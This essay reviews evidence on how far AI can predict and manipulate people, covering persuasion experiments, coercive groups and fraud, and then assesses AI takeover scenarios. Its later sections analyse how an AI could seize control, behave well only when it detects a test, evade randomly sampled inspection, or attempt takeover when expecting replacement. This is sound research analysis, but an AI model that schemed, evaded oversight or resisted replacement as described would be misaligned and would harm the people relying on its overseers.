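How much a manipulator needs to predict depends on the aim. Getting a particular person to do a particular thing, such as getting a bank clerk to approve a certain transfer on Friday, requires the most, and the limits on prediction apply most strongly to it. If the clerk would refuse in almost any mood, there may be no message that works. If the clerk is undecided, chance events in the brain or the office may decide the outcome, and even a perfect model would give only a probability.

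The task becomes much easier if any clerk will do. A manipulator with a 1% chance of persuading each clerk has a 63% chance of persuading at least one out of a hundred, if the attempts are independent. But a clerk who refuses may report the approach. If each refusal carries a 5% chance of a report, the chance that 99 clerks all keep quiet is less than 1%.

Shifting the average behavior of many people requires no knowledge of any individual, so the limits on predicting individuals hardly matter. A bank that wants more customers to choose a certain account can test two advertisements on a few thousand people and use the one that produces more sign-ups.

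Influencing one person over a long exchange relies more on feedback than on prediction, since each reply shows the manipulator how the person is reacting. Unpredictability slows this process but does not prevent it, as long as the person keeps listening.

One reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson was somewhat reassured, suggesting that if chaos in the mind forces a manipulator to keep intervening, a nature retreat would be enough to clear the influence. Another objected that people are easy to manipulate and that many humans already do it well without superintelligence. Persuasion experiments can partly test both claims.

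### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade participants of a position, and they rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

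Facts and evidence worked better than psychological strategies. Telling the models to focus on information raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. However, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI persuades better than people, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributed much of the disagreement to context. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested AI against experienced, motivated people. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The best performers won up to £1,000. Persuaders and participants communicated only by text, and nobody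 told the participants whether their partner was human.

| Persuader | Average change compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Lay people who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver rather than from predicting its listeners especially well. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

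A further experiment tested behaviour by letting 2,888 people donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. These results make Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion less plausible but don't refute it, because it concerned acts against people's own interest, and giving a few pence to a respected charity is hardly such an act.

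Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. When participants in the charity experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A single conversation therefore gives little lasting control over a person. But the fading may not be due to chaos, because people also forget arguments and hear new ones.

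### What knowing the individual adds

Comparing an AI that has information about its listener with one that has none roughly measures how much individual prediction adds to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. They gave the model people's initial opinions and reasons, trained it on conversations labelled with personal details, or used a second model to choose replies suited to the person. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, so about 95% of it did not depend on this information.

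*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a well-known study, seemed to show a much larger benefit. In it, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked it. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

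The study originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the information raised the odds by 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. Personalisation could therefore have helped a lot or not at all.

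*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that other findings also conflict. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, across seven smaller studies with 1,788 participants. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made decisions in a fictional situation they had no prior knowledge of. They were more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant had no information about them.

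Personalisation may add little partly because the personal data in these experiments were crude. Years of private messages might predict a person's reaction to an argument much better than their age and politics do. Comparing AIs with and without personal data also understates the value of adapting to the listener, because an AI without the data can still respond to what the person says. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of this difference comes from the extra time and information, but it suggests that reacting to a person during a conversation helps more than having a short profile of them beforehand.

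The same experiments included the closest existing test of emulate-and-search in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then used it to choose the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much, which corresponds to a small σ in the formula above. All the candidates for a given reply also followed the same persuasion strategy, so a wider search might gain more.

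### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A single conversation with a stranger is a poor test of long-term influence. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told some people's chatbots to argue against those people's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In a comparison group, a single open conversation about the policy moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

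The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people never encountered the subject. This rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who received arguments about basic income because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. People also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though the instruction was deliberately restrained.

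This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could transform its users' politics by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about long-term manipulation by a more determined AI. The chatbot did not measure each person's opinion of basic income and adjust its approach in response, so the experiment tested repeated exposure more than feedback control. It also didn't try to build a close relationship with people. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study in which giving an AI access to previous chats made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but did not affect their social and emotional health.

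Small average effects can matter when a campaign targets many people. Velez and colleagues estimate that their hidden campaign would have moved about one vote in a hundred on a basic income proposal, though the margin of error includes zero. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but would be useless to someone who needed to change one particular person's vote.

### Is there a ceiling?

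Larger models persuade better, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in computing power for training adds only about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, doubling a 13-point effect through size alone would take more than 100 million times as much computing power. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* found a similar pattern for short written messages. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Diminishing returns from size therefore don't imply that persuasion has reached a limit.

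Other results fit the idea of a low ceiling better. Moore and colleagues found that about half of their participants hardly changed their minds, while the rest moved early in the conversation and then drifted partly back. In the eight-week experiment, people whose earlier chats offered more openings for the subject had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. Listeners can also learn to resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a training exercise on how language models work lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of a group would otherwise have been persuaded, that would reduce the share to about 37%.

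Another possible explanation for the modest effects is that nearly all the tests involve strangers, a few minutes of text and a subject the researcher chose. When people have weaker preferences, the effects can be much larger. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book, and the share who picked a sponsored one ranged from 22% to 61% depending on how the computer presented the options. Random choice would have given 20%.

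The comparison with human experts also shows that a plateau in persuasion is not necessarily a limit. Among 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were, the highest was 9.9 points, and coaching the debaters made no reliable difference. The AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information more quickly, although the human results alone might have suggested that a text conversation could achieve no more than about 10 points. There could be a similar way to exceed current results, and newer models have since replaced those used in the published tests.

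The evidence therefore suggests that an AI becomes only somewhat more persuasive by growing larger or reading a short profile of its listener. We can infer much less from it about the most that any AI could achieve with months of access to someone who trusted it, and researchers could not ethically run the harmful versions of that experiment.

### Fraud, captivity and coercive groups

AI Impacts suspected that manipulation has a low ceiling and proposed checking this against the most effective "brainwashing" people have done to each other, but had not yet made the comparison. The word became popular during the Korean War, when Chinese captors subjected American prisoners to long political indoctrination. The captors controlled the prisoners' food, company and news, which is far more power than a chatbot has. Yet of the more than 4,000 American prisoners who survived, only 21 refused to go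 home after the war, though more collaborated in smaller ways during captivity.

Religious groups accused of brainwashing have also had low success rates. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker studied about 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in Britain. Around 90% did not join, and most of those who did left within a few years. The group's methods worked on a minority, but it could not convert whomever it chose.

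Coercive groups can have extreme influence over the members who stay. More than 900 people died at the Peoples Temple settlement in Jonestown in 1978. Many killed themselves on their leader's orders, though others, including the children, were murdered. A low recruitment rate therefore doesn't mean that manipulators have little power over committed followers.

Fraud likewise depends more on finding susceptible people than on controlling particular people. The computer scientist Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some email scams benefit from being implausible, because only the most trusting people reply. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, even though most people ignore most attempts.

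Some situations lead ordinary people to drastic acts even when nobody has selected them for it or knows them personally. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The men were not told that the shocks were fake, and 26 of them continued to the highest level. Some participants may have suspected the deception, but the result suggests that a manipulator with enough authority over the situation can sometimes get a person to do harm without predicting how that person differs from others.

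Human manipulators have always had to spend time on people who turn out not to be susceptible. If one long conversation in a thousand succeeds, a criminal who can hold 200 a year will find no victim in most years. A program that holds a million a year would find about a thousand, without being any more persuasive or any better at predicting who is susceptible.

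## What the limits mean for AI takeover scenarios

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people can't take it back. AI Impacts links the danger to "headroom", the gap between human ability and the best possible ability. People could put up serious resistance even to a superintelligence if they are already near the best possible level at the skills that decide a conflict, but would be at a serious disadvantage if they are far below it. Limits on prediction reduce the headroom for some skills, but how much this protects people depends on how far ahead an AI would have to predict their behavior.

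| How the AI gains control | What it must foresee about people |
|---|---|
| One remark starts a chain of events | Every reaction in the chain |
| It follows a strategy for several years | How rivals, voters and officials will act years from now |
| It revises its plan every day | Reactions until the next revision |
| It acts very fast | What people can do in the time available |
| It works in huge numbers | Roughly what ordinary planners foresee |
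| It uses superior technology or force | Whether people's defences will work |
| People gradually come to depend on it | Possibly nothing |

### Plans that need long-range foresight

The scenario in which a confined AI sets off a chain of events with one remark requires the most foresight, because the AI cannot intervene again. Chaos almost rules out such a plan. Each person's reaction changes the situation in which the next person acts, so one wrong prediction can spoil all the later ones. AI Impacts considers such plans impossible but grants that few people's worries depend on them.

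AI Impacts has similar doubts about a plan in which an AI threatens to simulate many copies of a person and torture them unless the person obeys. The threat might work on someone who couldn't tell whether they were the original or a copy. AI Impacts objects that the copies would have to be very good. But chaos is a weaker obstacle here, because a copy needs only the same memories and a convincing situation, and doesn't have to keep matching the original's thoughts. Recording those memories from a living brain would be harder.

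*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) gives examples of multi-year strategies, such as building up many companies or winning political campaigns in several countries. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that prepares in secret before it acts openly. Over several years, the effects of small accidents grow, other people react to what the AI does, and wars or inventions change the conditions in which its predictions worked. An AI that fixed every move at the start would almost certainly fail. However, companies and governments complete projects of this length without foreseeing the details, because they adjust their plans as they go.

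### Plans that need little foresight

An AI that revises its plan every day only has to predict people until the next revision. According to AI Impacts, people can likewise partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust what they do daily as new uncertainty grows. One respondent to Heninger and Johnson argues that intelligence is about pushing events in a chosen direction, not "being a brain in a vat and predicting things". Chaos limits a plan revised this often only moderately, but the AI needs constant access to information and to people, and it can't correct a mistake that exposes it.

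Very fast plans need even less foresight, because people's unpredictability over months hardly matters if events take hours. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) points out that an AI able to take control "before any human can react" would call for a very different approach from one that developed gradually over decades. The main obstacles to such a fast takeover are physical delays, since experiments, construction and transport take time however fast the AI thinks. Chaos could still slow the AI's rise to such power if the skills it needed improved little with extra intelligence.

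Other scenarios rely on the number of AI copies. Steven Byrnes, in another reply to Heninger and Johnson, imagines an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually capable people, each working 100 times faster than normal. It would do about 125,000 times as much thinking as the world's population does now. Byrnes accepts that this AI would not be omniscient. Its copies might predict an election no better than one well-informed person, because they would all rely on the same information, but they could do vastly more work. According to a comment on Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, such copies could also cooperate far better than the staff of any corporation, partly because they could share what they had learned directly. A shortage of computing hardware would limit them more than chaos would. They might also share blind spots and so make the same mistakes.

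An AI can also use superior technology or force instead of foresight. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that develops technology people don't understand and uses it before they know they are in a conflict. Such an AI would have to predict matter much better than people can. Some physical processes are chaotic and others may have no computational shortcut, so it would probably still need experiments. But engineers deal with such processes by testing designs and choosing ones that behave predictably.

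The last scenario may not involve a plan. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and spending. If AI did most of the work, this dependence would weaken, and people could lose influence even if no AI tried to take it from them. The limits on prediction don't protect people here and may make matters worse, because nobody can be sure in advance which steps towards dependence on AI will be hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people can keep control of AI as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. That disagreement is about how institutions will adopt AI, and results about chaos do little to settle it.

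### Barak and Edelman on distant goals

Barak and Edelman offer the most developed argument that unpredictability makes a takeover less likely. They distinguish between short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, where others can judge the result on its own merits, and long-term goals, such as choosing a company's strategy for the next decade. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields. Their argument is that this won't be enough:

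1. Forecasts get worse with distance, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
2. Superior intelligence therefore gives a smaller advantage in long-term strategy than in engineering.
3. People will have short-term AI systems to help them with engineering, security and analysis.
4. An AI with long-term goals would therefore face opponents who had much the same technical help, and it would be only slightly better than them at strategy.

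Barak and Edelman compare two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser can explain how each decision would improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that no one could explain briefly, as when a chess program gives up its queen because of a huge number of possible continuations. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work in a world with so much chance, or that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

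They also expect long-term planning to be hard to train. If each step of a task carries a 5% risk of a dead end, an AI will complete 20 steps in 36% of its attempts, but 200 steps only about once in 28,500 attempts. It would therefore rarely have a success to learn from. This obstacle now looks less serious than it did in 2022. Trainers can reward progress along the way, and they have since used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach language models long tasks such as programming.

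The first step of the argument also needs a qualification, because the advantage of better prediction grows as forecasts reach further ahead, before it disappears. A weather forecaster who can see 10 days ahead will do about as well for tomorrow as one who can see 7, and about as badly for next month, but will have the largest advantage at around 8 or 9 days. Barak and Edelman make a similar point by quoting Tetlock's advice to forecasters to concentrate on questions that are neither too easy nor hopelessly hard. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether the decisions in a takeover require predicting further ahead than the point where the AI's advantage is greatest.

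A more serious problem is that an advantage in short-term decisions can accumulate. Suppose two companies start with equal capital, and one grows by 20% a year and the other by 10%. After 30 years the first is nearly 14 times as large as the second, even if its managers never plan more than a year ahead. Money and technology are useful in almost any future, so an AI could pursue them without knowing how it would later use them. The AI's growth might stop if rivals copied its methods or governments intervened, but not because it predicted the distant future poorly.

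In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader also objected that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would choose simple short-term plans, where it did have an advantage. Barak and Edelman list hacking, technological research and economic productivity as areas where AI may do well, though they expect people to have similar tools. Another reader asked how easily an AI adviser could end up making the person's decisions. If the adviser is nearly always right, the person may come to approve whatever it suggests. A third reader supported the essay for a different reason. Gaining power often depends on trust, and people with AI advisers might win because others would trust them more than they would trust an AI acting alone.

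AI Impacts agrees with part of the argument. It thinks the relevant measure is how chaotic a system is, not just how far ahead someone needs to look. It also argues that doing as well as possible in a chaotic system can still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply, but that each further increase in intelligence helps less. AI Impacts therefore expects the gap between people and a superintelligence to be smaller than one might assume, but not close to zero, and thinks people with narrow AI tools would be unlikely to compete effectively.

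### Intelligence tests and Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data from Sweden, where the army tested nearly all young men at about 18. If intelligence were the key to long-term decisions, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores. The tests used a scale from 1 to 9. Barak and Edelman cite only the cognitive scores, but psychologists also interviewed the men and gave them a score for leadership:

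| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| General population | 5.1 | 5.3 |

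Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average on the cognitive test, and heads of larger companies about 0.85. This fits the idea that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. But heads of larger companies had the highest leadership scores, so the gap may instead exist because companies look for a mixture of abilities.

Choosing people for several abilities lowers their average on each one, as a reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out. If companies chose the top one in a thousand men on intelligence alone, those men's average intelligence would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If companies chose the same fraction by giving equal weight to intelligence and nine unrelated traits, the men's average intelligence would be only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean.

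*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 became chief executives. It looked at cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability (from the psychologists' interviews) and height. On the three traits combined, heads of large companies were about level with or above doctors, lawyers and engineers. The typical one was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability and in the top 5% for the combination. However, more than 100 times as many managers had a better combination than this and did not become head of a large company during the study's seven years.

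Adams and colleagues also found that the traits explained little of the variation in how chief executives ran their companies. This gives Barak and Edelman some support, though it applies to personality as well as intelligence. According to Science Norway, the researchers think many of the most intelligent people may not want the job because of its pressure and uncertainty. If so, chief executives' scores reflect willingness to lead as well as ability.

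All of these comparisons are also between humans. Even if ten more IQ points made little difference to a chief executive, we could not infer from that what a mind far outside the human range could do.

### An AI has to outdo people, not physics

Critics object that the argument from chaos proves too much, because it would also rule out human achievements, including conquests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, used the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers. The next year the Aztecs drove him from their capital and killed much of his force, but in 1521 he captured the city with the help of many thousands of local allies. He could not have foreseen these events, or the smallpox epidemic that killed so many of his opponents. The example is limited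 evidence, because it is famous for having succeeded and because the epidemic was luck, but it shows that a takeover doesn't require long-range prediction.

AI Impacts anticipates the objection and notes that some parts of human behaviour aren't chaotic, some chaotic behaviour has predictable statistics, and people can often understand others because their brains are similar. With these qualifications, the argument no longer rules out human achievements or most takeover scenarios, since an AI could use much of the same regularity.

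A competitor also doesn't need to predict nearly as well as is possible, only better than its opponents. In June 1944 the Allies postponed the invasion of Normandy because of bad weather. Their forecasters then predicted a short improvement on 6 June, while the Germans expected the bad weather to continue, and the German commander Erwin Rommel had gone home for his wife's birthday. Nobody could have forecast that morning's weather a month earlier, but a better forecast one or two days ahead was enough to help the Allies achieve surprise. Their forecast was better largely because they had more weather observations from the Atlantic, which suggests that better data can matter more than greater intelligence.

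The size of an AI's advantage over people would depend on the skill. In 2026, AI systems were about as good as professionals at forecasting world events up to a few months ahead, so AI's main advantage may lie in speed, numbers or technology.

### Foreseeing who will win without foreseeing the moves

People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Garry Kasparov playing chess against a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky would guess the same next move for either player, because he isn't good enough at chess to tell their moves apart, but he can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can expect to arrive even though they may not know where the car will turn. In both cases the prediction relies on knowing what someone wants and how good they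 are at getting it.

Chess ratings turn this into a number. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the highest human rating ever is 2882 and the best programs are above 3600. With a difference of 718 points, the program should score about 98%. The figure is only approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.

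So a takeover isn't implausible just because nobody can describe exactly how it would happen, but this doesn't show that an AI would win. We are confident in Kasparov because of his record in a game with fixed rules, where both sides start with equal pieces. No AI has such a record in taking over the world, and people would start with most of the resources. Even the best chess program would lose to a competent amateur if it had only a king and pawns against a full set of pieces. Anyone forecasting that an AI would win therefore has to consider whether its skill would outweigh people's advantage in resources, and whether it could reduce that advantage before any open conflict.

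### The same limits apply to defenders

People trying to prevent a takeover can't foresee everything an AI will do either. AI Impacts thinks the best current way to predict other people is to imagine oneself in their position. This may fail with an AI, whose goals and ways of thinking could be very different from a person's.

However, defenders can study an AI in ways that nobody can study a person. They can copy it, restore it to an earlier state and see how it responds to thousands of situations. Unlike a copied brain, a copied AI with the same inputs and settings can behave almost identically to the original, with small differences because chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. But defenders can't reproduce every situation the AI will meet, and an AI that could tell a test from a real opportunity might behave well only in the test.

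Some defences work without predicting the attacker, just as a lock can stop a burglar whose plans are unknown. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI tools could help people prove that important software has no security flaws, which would make hacking harder for human criminals too. But a proof covers only what it specifies, so an attacker might still exploit something outside it, such as a hardware fault. People would also rely on AI to build and check many of these defences, and those systems might help the attacking AI if they shared its hidden goals.

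Defenders can also make some of their decisions at random, such as which of an AI's actions to inspect. If they inspect 5% of its actions, they have a 99.4% chance of inspecting at least one of 100 harmful ones. If the AI needs only one harmful action to succeed, the chance is 5%. The random choices must come from a source that the AI can neither read nor influence, as one reply to Heninger and Johnson emphasises.

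### Deterrence and haste

Secret plans are riskier when people are hard to predict. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation with people at 60, and being caught and shut down at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 60%. If uncertainty about how people will react lowers that chance from 80% to 50%, the AI will not try.

The result depends heavily on what the AI expects if it cooperates. If it thinks its developers will soon replace it, it might value cooperation at only 10, and even a 50% chance of success would be more than enough to make a takeover attempt worthwhile. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose giving AI systems some legal rights, such as the right to make contracts, partly so that they would have more to gain from peace. Deterrence also depends on the AI judging its chances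 sensibly. An overconfident AI might try anyway and do great damage before it failed.

The risk of discovery can also favour faster plans. A plan with a 5% chance of discovery each month has an 86% chance of staying secret for three months, but only a 16% chance for three years. The same risk gives an AI a reason to involve as few people as possible. An AI that couldn't prepare quickly might instead behave well and wait until people depended on it more. Defenders would then have little to discover, but they would also have time to improve their tests or replace the AI.
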